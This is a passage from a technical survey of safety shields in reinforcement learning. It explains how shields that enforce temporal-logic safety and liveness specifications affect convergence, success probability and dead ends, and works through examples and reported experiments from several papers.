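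The rule against two consecutive moves right covers the 4×4 grid, because the robot can reach any cell by a route that does not end with a move right. Chen's second rule allows a move right only immediately after a move down. It does not cover the grid, because no move down ends in the top row, so the robot can never move right there.

The unrestricted values can mislead a robot that must keep obeying the rule. Suppose the robot has just moved down into the cell one row above and two columns left of the goal. Without the rule, it can reach the goal in three moves whether it starts by going down or right. If it can't move right twice in a row, starting with "right" still takes three moves (right, down, right), but starting with "down" takes four, because the robot must bump into the border between its two moves right. The values that Chen's method preserves are the same for both choices, which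 is correct if the supervisor is removed after training but wrong if the shield is permanent.

Coverage is also stricter than necessary if the aim is only to keep the best policy. A rule that forbids entering some state can never cover the environment, because the learner can never try the actions in that state. The courier's shield therefore fails the coverage requirement, since it blocks "shortcut" on every visit to a and keeps the courier away from x. Yet the policy that alternates between the two rooms succeeds with probability 1 with or without the shield.

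## What a safety shield can cost: lower success and dead ends

The shield does not lower the courier's chance of success, because the corridor is a safe way to serve both rooms. If every route to a task carries some risk, a surely safe shield blocks them all, and the highest achievable probability of success falls. A safety shield also does not keep the agent out of dead ends, and it can create new ones by blocking actions.

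### Putting safety before the task

In 2021, Bozkurt and colleagues trained an agent with three objectives in strict order of priority. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying a safety formula. Among the policies that reach this maximum, it then maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL task. Among the policies that remain, it maximises a discounted reward for performance, such as low energy use. The agent has no shield and no model of the environment.

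Instead, it learns which actions to discard. In each product state, it keeps the actions that preserve the highest achievable probability of staying safe. A policy maximises safety exactly when it uses only these actions. In the smaller MDP that remains, the learner keeps the actions that preserve the highest probability of completing the task. Using only these actions is necessary but not sufficient to maximise that probability, because an agent could choose a harmless "wait" action forever. The learner therefore gives every remaining action a positive probability.

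In the winning region, where the agent can still be surely safe, the first step keeps exactly the actions that a most permissive shield would allow. The learner thus finds by trial and error the shielded MDP that a designer would compute from a model. Outside this region, the learner still finds the least risky actions, whereas a surely safe shield allows no actions.

The learner keeps three tables of values. In the safety table, each safe step earns a small reward r and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r, so a run that stays safe forever earns about 1, while one that violates safety early earns almost nothing. The task table uses the two-discount scheme. The learner keeps an action if its value is within a small threshold of the best one. The third table scores performance. The agent usually picks the remaining action with the highest performance score, but with a small probability v it picks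 a remaining action at random. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if the reward parameters, the thresholds and v are small enough, and the step sizes and exploration shrink suitably, the learner converges to a policy that is optimal first for safety and then for the task, with performance within a chosen margin of the best.

The margin is needed because there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in one state and 0 in another, and the task requires it to visit the second state infinitely often. The agent can always earn more by visiting the second state less often, but it fails the task if it stops visiting.

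Their 5×6 grid shows how putting safety first can lower the chance of completing the task. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The task is to reach the right part of the grid, eventually stay there, and visit one of its cells infinitely often. The safety formula forbids spending two consecutive steps in a cell labelled d, which lies on one of the two routes.

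| Route | Safety | Task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through d | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Between the absorbing cells | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the first route, an agent that slips sideways in d hits the boundary or an obstacle and stays in d for a second step. The second route passes through two cells where a slip traps the agent in an absorbing cell, so it gets through with probability 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the whole specification takes the first route, while one that puts safety first or has a surely safe shield takes the second.

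The learner found the second route after about 131,000 episodes of 1,024 steps each, or about 134 million steps. Next to d, it discarded every action that could slip into d. Its performance return was about 85 out of a possible 88 because, in the right part of the grid, it still chose at random among the actions that remained 5% of the time.

This learner violates the safety formula while it learns because, when it explores, it chooses among all actions, including those it has already judged unsafe. The probability of exploring fell from 0.5 to 0.005 in the experiment. A shield would have prevented these violations, but only with a model that showed how a slip in d can end. Another weakness is that the safety threshold fell only to 0.05 in the experiment, so an action that causes a violation with probability 0.01 could still be judged safe. An agent that kept taking this action would eventually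 violate the formula with probability 1.

### One reward for several ordered objectives

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) allows the objectives to be ranked in any order and combines them into a single reward. Each objective has its own automaton, and a tracker records which automata have recently taken an accepting transition. The agent can "cash in" these records when it chooses. Cashing in clears the tracker and, with a small probability, moves the run to a sink, where the agent receives the sum of the recorded objectives' weights.

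The weights determine whether the agent puts safety before the task. Suppose the courier's corridor is closed, so that in room a it can only wait or take the shortcut, and its task is to reach q once. Waiting forever gives a safety probability of 1 and a task probability of 0. Taking the shortcut once, then going back and waiting, gives 0.9 for both. If safety has weight w and the task has weight 1, waiting scores w and the shortcut scores 0.9w + 0.9, so the agent puts safety first only if w is above 9.

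The paper's rule sets each weight to at least 1 + 1/δ times the next one, where δ is the smallest nonzero difference between any two deterministic stationary policies in the probability of satisfying an objective. Here δ is 0.1, which gives a weight of at least 11. With these weights and a small enough chance of moving to the sink, the policy with the highest reward respects the order of the objectives. But a designer who does not know the transition probabilities does not know δ either. Bozkurt and colleagues' thresholds depend on similar unknown gaps.

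*Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), a later extension, also uses weights to explore compromises. In one example, an agent can flip two biased coins up to four times or set both to heads. The first coin, which lands heads with probability 1/12, must never show heads. The second, which lands heads with probability 1/4, must show heads at least once. As the weight shifts from the safety objective to the other one, the learned policy changes from no flips to more and more flips, and finally to setting both coins to heads. A surely safe shield permits only the policy with no flips, even though four flips satisfy both objectives with probability (11/12)⁴ · (1 − (3/4)⁴), about 0.48, if the coins are independent.

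### Why the loss comes only from risks along the way

End components explain when a shield lowers the probability of success. Suppose the specification is "always safe, and b infinitely often" and the safety automaton never leaves its error state. With probability 1, a run settles in some end component. If the run satisfies the specification, this component contains a state labelled b and no error state. By definition, every outcome of the component's actions stays inside it, so the agent can stay there and be safe on every run. All the component's states are therefore in the winning region, and the shield allows all the component's actions.

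The same argument applies to any liveness part if we replace b with the accepting states of its automaton. The shield therefore preserves every end component in which the agent could satisfy the specification, and removes only risks that the agent would take before reaching one.

For example, the courier with the closed corridor needs only one trip through the shortcut to reach q once, after which it can wait safely forever. The shield blocks that trip and cuts the probability of success from 0.9 to 0. If the courier must instead visit p and q infinitely often, it needs the shortcut in every round, so it fails with probability 1 even without a shield. If the task requires a hundred trips, the courier succeeds with probability 0.00003 without the shield.

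Two grids from Hahn and colleagues (2021) show the same contrast. In both, each move takes the robot one or two cells, with equal probability if there is room. In the 4×4 grid, the robot must keep visiting four cells, and every tour risks entering a dangerous cell. In the 4×7 grid, the robot must keep visiting either of two pairs of cells. It can reach one pair by a single risky crossing and then keep visiting that pair safely.

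| Environment and task | Best probability of safety and task together | With a surely safe shield |
|---|---|---|
| Bozkurt and colleagues' 5×6 grid | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hahn and colleagues' 4×7 grid | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Hahn and colleagues' 4×4 grid | 0 | 0 |
| Two coins | 0.48 | 0 |
| Courier without corridor, reach q once | 0.90 | 0 |
| Courier without corridor, visit p and q forever | 0 | 0 |

A surely safe shield does not lower the highest achievable probability of success if some policy satisfies the whole specification with probability 1. In a finite MDP such a policy is surely safe, so a most permissive shield allows it. The shield can lower success only when the best unshielded policy can fail, but the loss can then be almost total. If the shortcut failed once in a million trips, the shield would still cut the chance of reaching q from 0.999999 to 0. A designer who finds this too strict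 can recover some of the lost success with a shield that tolerates a small risk.

### Dead ends that the shield allows or creates

In the 4×7 grid, the robot's crossing succeeds at once if its first move takes it two cells. If the move takes it only one cell, a second attempt may carry it into danger. An agent that puts the task first tries again and gets across safely with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. For an agent that puts safety first, the only safe action left is to push against the northern wall, so the robot stays where it is forever. Discarding the risky action turns the cell into a dead end, and a shield would have the same effect. A designer therefore has to look for dead ends in the shielded MDP, because the shield can block exits in the original floor plan.

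The closet is a dead end with or without a shield, and on the original floor plan the courier has to enter it to learn to avoid it. Suppose the courier explores 10% of the time by picking evenly between "back" and "door". Even after its estimates are correct, it still opens the door on 5% of its visits to b, so the probability that it avoids the closet for 100 visits to b in a row is only 0.006. Each mistake ends an episode in a simulator, but in a real building someone has to retrieve the robot.

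### Shielding the region where success is possible with probability 1

A stronger shield can keep the agent inside the set R of product states from which some policy satisfies the whole specification with probability 1. Checking whether a state is in R resembles the test for machine closure, applied to the environment and its random transitions instead of to sequences of labels. The following procedure computes R.

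1. Start with the states and actions of the shielded MDP.
2. Delete every state from which no path leads to an accepting state.
3. Delete every action that may lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the courier's product, (c, 0) has no path to an accepting state, so step 2 deletes it. (c, 2) is accepting, but its only action leads to (c, 0), so step 3 deletes it too, and then deletes "door". The remaining states (a, 0), (b, 1) and (a, 2) all have a path to (a, 2), so the procedure stops.

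This shield never interferes with a policy that succeeds with probability 1, because such a policy cannot enter a state from which success with probability 1 is impossible. The shield also helps exploration, because any policy that always gives every allowed action at least a fixed probability β > 0 completes the task with probability 1.

To prove this, let n be the number of states in R and let m be the smallest positive transition probability. From every state in R, some path of allowed actions reaches an accepting state within n steps, even if the agent starts in an accepting state and has to return to one. At each step, the agent picks the right action with probability at least β, and the environment produces the right outcome with probability at least m. The agent therefore visits an accepting state within the next n steps with probability at least

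c = (β · m)ⁿ > 0.

Allowed actions keep the agent in R, so the same bound holds for every later block of n steps. The probability of no accepting visit in k blocks is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows, so the agent makes an accepting visit with probability 1. The same argument applies after each visit, so the agent makes infinitely many accepting visits with probability 1. It also satisfies the safety part on every run, because R contains only safe states.

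Without a fixed lower bound on action probabilities, the courier may stop making progress even if every action always has a positive probability. Suppose room b has a "wait" action, and after k − 1 waits in a row the courier goes back with probability 1/(k + 1)². The courier then waits forever with probability (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 0.5. Exploration that fades too quickly can therefore stop progress, and so can a trained policy that always waits. The shield must allow "wait" because any finite number of waits is harmless.

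A policy that completes the task with probability 1 can also take very long to do so. A courier that waits 99% of the time spends 100 steps in b on average before it leaves. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the STARs* that policies that give every action a positive probability inside a suitable end component satisfy the specification with probability 1, but in practice may visit the required states extremely rarely.

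The reward still helps turn random exploration into steady progress, and the stronger shield makes a suitable reward much easier to choose. Suppose accepting visits earn a positive reward, all other rewards are zero, and every discount factor is below 1. The agent can reach an accepting state from every state in R, so the optimal value is positive everywhere in R. If an optimal stationary policy settled in a set of states with no accepting state, its value there would be 0, contradicting the positive optimal value. An optimal stationary policy therefore visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

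This holds for every r between 0 and 1 in the two-discount scheme, and even for one point per visit with γ = 0.9. The stronger shield blocks the earlier lift, which strands the courier half the time, so the agent can no longer choose it over the detour. A poor choice of r can still slow learning, but it cannot change whether the optimal policy completes the task.

### What this shield requires of the model

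Unlike a safety shield, the stronger shield also requires the labels and transitions that matter for the task, and it works on a product that includes the liveness automaton. It does not require exact probabilities, because the procedure only checks whether a transition is possible.

It needs a transition graph with no missing transitions and no imaginary ones. Missing transitions are as dangerous as they are for a safety shield. Imaginary transitions only make a safety shield stricter, but in the procedure for R, an imaginary exit from the closet would create a path to an accepting state, so the shield would allow "door".

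The procedure also treats chance differently from the safety game. Suppose "corridor" leaves the courier in room a with probability 0.1. Repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 1, so the procedure keeps room a. The safety game would remove room a, because the opponent could make every attempt fail. The procedure's approach is useful when failures are independent random events, but wrong when a blocked corridor can stay blocked.

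If the reward automaton is an LDBA, the stronger shield must also block any jump out of R, such as a premature jump in the automaton for FG p. A safety shield does not need to block these jumps.

No such shield exists if the agent starts outside R. In Bozkurt and colleagues' grid, the best policy satisfies the whole specification with probability 0.8, so the starting cell is outside R. A designer could use an ordinary safety shield until the agent enters R, then switch to the stronger one. Before the switch, the reward still has to guide the agent, and r has to be small enough.

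### Shields that push the agent towards the goal

Keeping the goal reachable does not make a fixed policy pursue it. Anand and colleagues' shields, called STARs, change the action probabilities of a trained policy so that it eventually makes progress. They rely on a strategy template, a compact description of many winning policies, which a program computes from the specification and the transition graph. A template has three parts:

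- unsafe actions, which the agent must never take;
- co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often;
- live groups, which are sets of actions such that if the agent keeps returning to states where a group's actions are available, it must also keep taking an action from the group.

If room b had a "wait" action, the courier's template would list "door" as unsafe, because the task is impossible from the closet, and would put "back" in a live group. For FG p, actions that leave the area where p holds could be co-live.

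At runtime, the shield gives unsafe actions probability 0 and counts how often the agent uses each co-live action or passes up each live group. It lowers a co-live action's probability with each use, and raises the probability of a live group's actions each time the agent passes up the group. When the agent takes an action from the group, that group's count returns to zero. An enforcement parameter sets the size of these changes. The shield then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes actions with probabilities at or below a threshold, and rescales again.

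Suppose the policy in b waits with probability 0.95 and goes back with probability 0.05, and the enforcement parameter is 0.1. After ten waits in a row, the weight of "back" has risen from 0.05 to 1.05, so its probability is 1.05/2, or about 0.53. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield removes "wait" after 85 waits, and the courier must go back. A smaller parameter interferes less with the original policy, and an operator can raise the parameter when the task becomes urgent.

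Anand and colleagues prove that runs from the winning region satisfy the specification, either surely or with probability 1, depending on which template the designer computes. They also prove that, with suitable parameters, the shield has an arbitrarily small effect on the probability of any fixed-length history that can still satisfy the specification. If every state is winning, the policy also keeps almost all its discounted reward. For average reward, their proof requires the whole MDP to be one end component in which the agent can satisfy the specification, so that the agent can alternate forever between collecting reward and making progress.

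They tested STARs in three environments. The first was a set of 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, where the starting policy maximised average reward and ignored the region it was supposed to keep visiting. Raising the enforcement parameter increased visits and reduced reward, especially when the region was far from the rewards. At similar levels of reward, the shield produced far more visits than mixing random actions into the policy. In the second environment, a cooking game with two agents, they computed shields for graphs with 68,000 to 2.2 million states. The largest took about an hour.

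The third was a simulated lunar lander with a randomly placed landing pad. The original policy had learned to land without crashing, but its reward did not depend on the pad.

| Shield | Landings on the pad, out of 200 runs | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STAR | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield stopped the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, and the STAR did this while also steering it towards the pad. The STAR's guarantee does not apply here because the template came from a 60×60 grid of positions in which each action moves the lander exactly one cell. The simulator has eight dimensions and much more complex dynamics, so the 87% is purely empirical.

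### Shields that adapt to broken assumptions

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use a fragment of LTL called GR(1) in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must meet whenever the assumptions hold. Both can include initial conditions, rules about single steps, and events that must happen infinitely often. This restricted form lets a program solve the corresponding game in polynomial time, whereas full LTL can take doubly exponential time.

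Georgescu and colleagues' shield allows every action that keeps the agent in the winning region for safety and liveness together. It would therefore block the courier's "door" action, but it would let the courier wait forever. They state that the shield keeps liveness achievable without enforcing it, so an agent still needs a reward, or some other reason, to make progress.

In the game, the environment is an opponent, so liveness often requires an explicit assumption about how it behaves. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high but stay off when methane is present. If the designer also requires that high water always eventually clears, the task becomes impossible, since methane might never go away. The example therefore includes the assumption that methane is infinitely often absent for two consecutive steps. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the monitor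 can only warn the operator when there has been no such methane-free period for a long time.

When a finite history shows that the environment has broken an assumption, the system weakens the assumptions to allow what happened. It then checks whether the agent can still meet its guarantees, weakens those too if it cannot, and computes a new shield. The initial mine specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the repaired specification requires pumping at high water only if no methane is present.

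In the mine experiment, the environment broke this assumption only after training. Over ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired safety rules in every evaluation episode and received an average reward of −765. Agents with the original shield, which allowed any action when its rules conflicted, averaged −747 but did not satisfy the repaired rules in any episode. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification always satisfied them, but its average reward was only −1,018 because it could not choose when to pump.

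In a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast after training. In every evaluation episode, the adaptive shield kept the oxygen from running out, while the original shield failed to do so. Still, the average reward of agents with the adaptive shield fell from 225 in training to 59.

These success rates measure only the safety guarantees, so they do not show whether the agents still met their liveness goals. In Seaquest, the repair weakened the requirement to rescue divers at depths the submarine could no longer reach. This may be the right response to a changed environment, but the agent then succeeds at an easier task. A repair during training would also change the shielded MDP, so the convergence argument would have to start again with the new shield.

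### Enforcing progress or rewarding it

None of these experiments compares a progress-enforcing shield with a reward computed from the same liveness specification. In the grids and the lunar lander, Anand and colleagues deliberately started with policies that had no incentive to complete the added task. Their results show that a shield can redirect such a policy without retraining, but not that the shielded policy would beat an agent trained for the task from the start.

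A reward requires no model of the parts of the environment that matter only for the task, and it still makes sense when the best achievable probability of success is below 1. Enforcement is more attractive when the designer knows the transition graph, when dead ends have serious consequences, or when the task changes after training. STARs handle the last case by combining the templates for the old and new specifications, provided the agent can still satisfy both from its current state.

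For a robot with a known floor plan, it makes sense to use a fixed shield for R during training and STARs after deployment. The fixed shield keeps the robot out of dead ends without affecting convergence. STARs suit the deployed policy better because their effect depends on counters and on the policy's action probabilities, which change while the agent learns. If the trained courier always goes straight back from b, the counter for "back" stays at zero and the STAR changes nothing. If a flaw in the policy makes the courier wait indefinitely, the counter rises until the STAR sends it back to a.

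## Shields that tolerate some risk or are learned during training

A surely safe shield blocks a route that fails once in a million trips, even if no other route completes the task. It also needs a model that includes every possible transition. Some shields instead tolerate a small probability of violation, and others learn the model from data. Either change affects the convergence argument, which relied on a fixed shield and on every run being safe.

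### Limiting the risk of each step

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare the available actions by their risk. The risk of an action is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action u if

δ · risk(u) ≤ risk of the safest action in that state,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do.

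If a state has a surely safe action, the right side is 0, so any δ above 0 blocks every risky action there. In room a, this shield therefore blocks "shortcut", as the classical shield does. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which allows an action if it raises the risk by no more than a fixed amount.

Neither version bounds the overall risk. At each step, the shield evaluates actions as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, regardless of the risks it has already taken. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent twice chooses between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1, then takes an unavoidable step that also fails with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure is 0.19 if the agent takes one optional risk and 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, if it takes both. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows both, so it cannot keep the total below 0.2.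 Jansen and colleagues themselves point out that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability.

In a repeating task, risk accumulates. Suppose the courier's shortcut failed with probability 0.001 and an additive shield tolerated exactly that much risk. The shield would allow the shortcut on every lap. The probability that the courier is still safe after 1,000 laps would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37, and it would approach 0 as the laps continued.

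The courier can still learn from the reward to use the corridor, but only if r is small enough. A poor choice of r can make the courier fail its task, as it can with a surely safe shield, but with this shield it can also lead the courier into the hazard.

Jansen and colleagues describe a stricter rule that allows an action only if its risk stays below an absolute limit even when the worst possible choices follow. They warn that this rule may leave the agent with no allowed action.

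In the experiments, their own shield looks only ten steps ahead, because the probability of a violation over an infinite run is often 1 and errors in a learned model accumulate over time. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its 300 training games and the unshielded agent won 4%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game. The shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

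### Why a risk limit rules out a most permissive shield

A designer can instead limit the probability ν that a run ever violates the safety part. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield both enforces this limit on every policy and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

In the example for ν = 0.5, the agent first moves to a left or right room with probability 0.5 each. In either room, it can choose a safe exit or a door that always leads to the hazard. A policy that chooses the door in both rooms violates safety with probability 1, so the shield must change its choice in at least one room.

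Suppose the shield changes the unsafe policy's choice in the left room. Another policy chooses the door in the left room and the exit in the right room. This policy is safe, since its risk is 0.5. But in the left room it has the same history and makes the same choice as the unsafe policy, so the shield changes its choice too. The same argument applies if the shield changes the choice in the right room.

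The limit covers all branches of the policy, but the shield has access only to the current run. This is a problem except when ν = 0, because then a risky action on any branch already exceeds the limit.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour there. It adds up the extra risk of each choice on the current run, weighted by the probability of reaching that point. If a choice would push the total over the limit, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the two-room example it allows the door in both rooms, because each door adds only 0.5 to the total.

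The pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour on the other branches. In the left room, it assumes the agent would have chosen the door on the right, which already uses up the limit of 0.5. It therefore allows only the safe exit in each room. This shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as the classical shield.

A saturated shield lies between the two. It guarantees that risk stays within the limit, and no safe shield allows all of its policies plus others. In the two-room example, a saturated shield can allow the left door with probability up to p and the right door with probability up to 1 − p. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each value of p gives a different saturated shield.

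Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they give no general algorithm for computing one exactly. Their program instead builds toward one, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adding choices that an agent has made after particular histories. For each addition, it computes the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow and rejects the addition if this risk exceeds ν.

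The program can work offline from a log or online while the agent acts. The online version blocks a new choice at first and decides after the episode whether to allow it in future. This delay is necessary because, if the program could approve choices immediately, it would approve the left door in runs that reach the left room and the right door in runs that reach the right room, which would bring the overall risk back to 1.

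The following results are for a limit of 0.2 and an agent that maximises its reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of a violation, then the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Environment | No shield | Classical | Additive, step by step | Built online | Built offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
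| Drone, 13×8 grid | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, 21×15 grid | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

In the first two environments, the additive shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. In the third, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the new shields, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. The new shields handled at least 700 decisions per second and used less than 500 MB of extra memory. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

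These experiments measure how much freedom a shield leaves to a given agent. They don't test what an agent learns under the shield.

### How the choice of shield changes the optimum

With the most permissive surely safe shield, the learner has one well-defined maximum, but with a risk limit, the maximum depends on which saturated shield the designer has built.

Suppose the courier starts on the west or east side of a building with probability 0.5 each. It can stay there forever, which is safe, or cross once to a floor where it can serve both rooms forever without risk. The crossing ends in the hazard with probability 0.1 from the west and 0.4 from the east. The risk limit is 0.2.

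| Saturated shield | Overall risk if the courier always crosses when allowed | Probability of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| West crossing always allowed, east crossing with probability up to 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.675 |
| East crossing always allowed, west crossing never | 0.2 | 0.30 |

If the courier starts in the east in its first episode and proposes to cross, the online program approves the crossing, which uses up the whole limit. The program then rejects every later proposal to cross from the west. Even if the learner converges perfectly, it can succeed less than half as often as it could have under the other shield.

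Once shield construction stops, the earlier convergence argument mostly applies. The shield depends on a finite number of stored histories, so the learner's state must record which of them the current run still matches. A shield can ignore the history, but this can make it more restrictive. On the smaller drone grid, a shield that depended only on the current state allowed 24% of actions, compared with 66% for the offline shield with memory. The learner must also treat each randomised choice, such as "cross with probability 0.75", as a separate action, because Q-learning otherwise looks for a deterministic policy. The result is still a finite MDP, so a small enough r exists.

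Satisfying the liveness part no longer guarantees satisfying the whole specification, because some runs violate the safety part. The reward automaton should therefore track the whole specification.

The limit also applies to each episode separately, so training for 100,000 episodes with ν = 0.01 can produce about 1,000 violations without breaking the guarantee.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

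In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's state includes its remaining risk allowance, which starts at the risk limit ν. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for every possible next state. Each allowance must be at least the lowest achievable risk from that state, and the average of these allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current allowance.

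In the crossing example, the agent has an allowance of 0.2 and can assign 0.1 to the west and 0.3 to the east. It can then always cross when it starts in the west, and cross with probability 0.75 when it starts in the east. This is the better of the two policies in the table. The agent can also choose the worse one by assigning 0 and 0.4, so the order of the first episodes no longer matters.

The paper proves, under some technical assumptions, that every policy the shield allows is safe and that every safe policy is available under the shield. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because their shields must evaluate a choice from the current run alone, whereas here the agent has already committed to a risk limit for the branches it does not visit.

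If the risk estimates behind the shield are exact, the shield also preserves the highest probability of satisfying the liveness part, because it excludes no safe policy. A learner is less certain to find a policy that achieves this probability. The remaining risk allowance can take infinitely many values, so the convergence theorem for a finite table does not apply directly. The experiments used proximal policy optimization with a heuristic for assigning allowances.

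The same paper covers unknown transition probabilities. Its program samples each action many times, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, and builds a shield that works for every model within the intervals. For the courier, suppose the designer knows which ten transitions are possible and wants 95% confidence in the whole model, so each interval needs 99.5% confidence. If 100 out of 1,000 tries of "shortcut" end in the hazard, the interval runs from about 0.075 to 0.129. The shield uses the upper value, so with an allowance of 0.12 it lets the courier take its first shortcut with probability at most about 0.93. If the designer knew that the true risk was 0.1, the shield could always allow that trip.

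Collecting these samples on a real robot would cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent, so the method needs a simulator or existing data. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the method also needs a lower bound on their probabilities.

The paper tested two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields built from simple point estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. The robust shields met that level wherever the program could build them, and with more samples, their rewards approached those of a shield with a perfect model. In one Pac-Man variant, no robust shield existed when there were too few samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is stronger evidence for safety than the measurements.

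This shield is fixed before reinforcement learning starts, so new data does not change the allowed actions during training. Its optimality theorem for the unknown MDP concerns expected return, and the gap from the best safe policy shrinks as the model improves. For undiscounted returns, which are closest to a liveness objective, the theorem also requires all models within the intervals to have the same transition graph.

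### When a changing shield still allows convergence

If the shield changes during training, the learner faces a sequence of different MDPs. Learning still converges if the shield eventually stops changing and the learner then keeps trying every allowed action in every state it can reach.

The proof treats the shield's last change as a new start for Q-learning, which converges from any table of finite values. Dropping the earlier updates removes only finitely many step sizes, so the rest still meet Q-learning's conditions. The table therefore converges to the optimal values for the final shield, provided that each update takes its maximum over the actions that shield allows.

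The reward parameter r must also suit the final shielded MDP, because unblocking actions can lower the threshold below which r is small enough.

In a finite MDP, a shield that only unblocks actions eventually stops changing, since it can unblock each state-action pair only once. But the learner can take a long time to learn to use an action that is unblocked late. Suppose the step size is 1/t at training step t, and the shield unblocks an action after a million steps. If the learner tries the action every tenth step, its step sizes for that action add up to 1 only after about 22 billion steps. A separate step size of 1/n for the n-th try of each action avoids this delay.

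Some shields may keep changing throughout training. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. This cycle can continue forever. Their theorem about the shield covers only the lowest achievable risk, which stays the same. Heck and colleagues' online construction approaches a saturated shield but may not reach one in finite time. A designer can stop the construction after a fixed number of episodes and continue training with the resulting shield, which is still safe. The learner can then converge to the best policy that this shield allows.

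### A safe padding that grows with experience

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) combines rewards from an LDBA with a shield that the agent learns as it explores. The paper uses the term "safe padding" for the set of states and actions that the agent currently considers safe.

The agent can observe the labels of states up to a fixed distance away. From counts of its own actions' outcomes, it estimates the risk of a violation within the next few steps, assuming that every action after the first is the worst available. The algorithm blocks any action whose estimated risk reaches a critical value. At first, it allows only the least risky of the remaining actions. As the agent visits a state more often, the algorithm allows more actions there and looks fewer steps ahead.

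A label counts as unsafe if it would take the LDBA to a state from which it can no longer accept. The padding can therefore protect against some task failures as well as safety violations. But it would not identify the courier's closet as a dead end, because the automaton could still accept if the courier got out.

In a 20×20 grid where the agent had to cross a slippery bridge, padding reduced the share of episodes that ended in an unsafe cell from 36% to 0 over 500 episodes. Learning converged after 170 episodes with padding and 500 without it. In Pac-Man, padding reduced the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 53% to 11%. The Pac-Man comparison needs caution, because the paper reports a 47% success rate without padding but also a first win only after 80,000 episodes. Both tasks required the agent to reach goals once, so these experiments did not test tasks that repeat forever.

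The critical value in the bridge experiment was 0.82, so the algorithm could allow an action with an estimated risk of 0.8. Like the shield of Jansen and colleagues, the padding limits risk over only a few steps at a time. It therefore does not guarantee a low probability of a violation during training.

The convergence guarantee is also incomplete. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that Q-learning learns the optimal values whichever actions the agent chooses during training. This is true only if the agent keeps trying every action, and the padding can block some permanently. The update still takes its maximum over all actions, including the blocked ones. They argue that an optimal policy would never take the blocked actions, but acknowledge that the critical value can affect the final policy when safety and performance conflict. They do not prove a separate convergence theorem for the changing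 set of actions.

Even if the padding settles, it can settle on the wrong actions. As the algorithm is written, the first observed outcome of an action gets an estimated probability of 1. If the first try ends in the hazard, the estimated risk is therefore 1, and the agent never tries that action in that state again, even if the action's true risk is 0.01 and it is the only way to complete the task.

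The rewards are also a problem because the experiments used a constant reward and, in the bridge task, a constant discount factor of 0.9, which can favour a risky policy over one that always succeeds. Establishing the liveness guarantee would require a reward scheme with a small enough r, a maximum over allowed actions only, and a proof that the padding keeps every action the best policy needs.

### Proving safety before the bounds are known

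*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert write a shield whose rules contain bounds on unknown quantities. A proof completed before the agent acts shows that the shield is safe whenever these bounds are correct. The agent then uses measurements to tighten the bounds, so the shield allows more actions.

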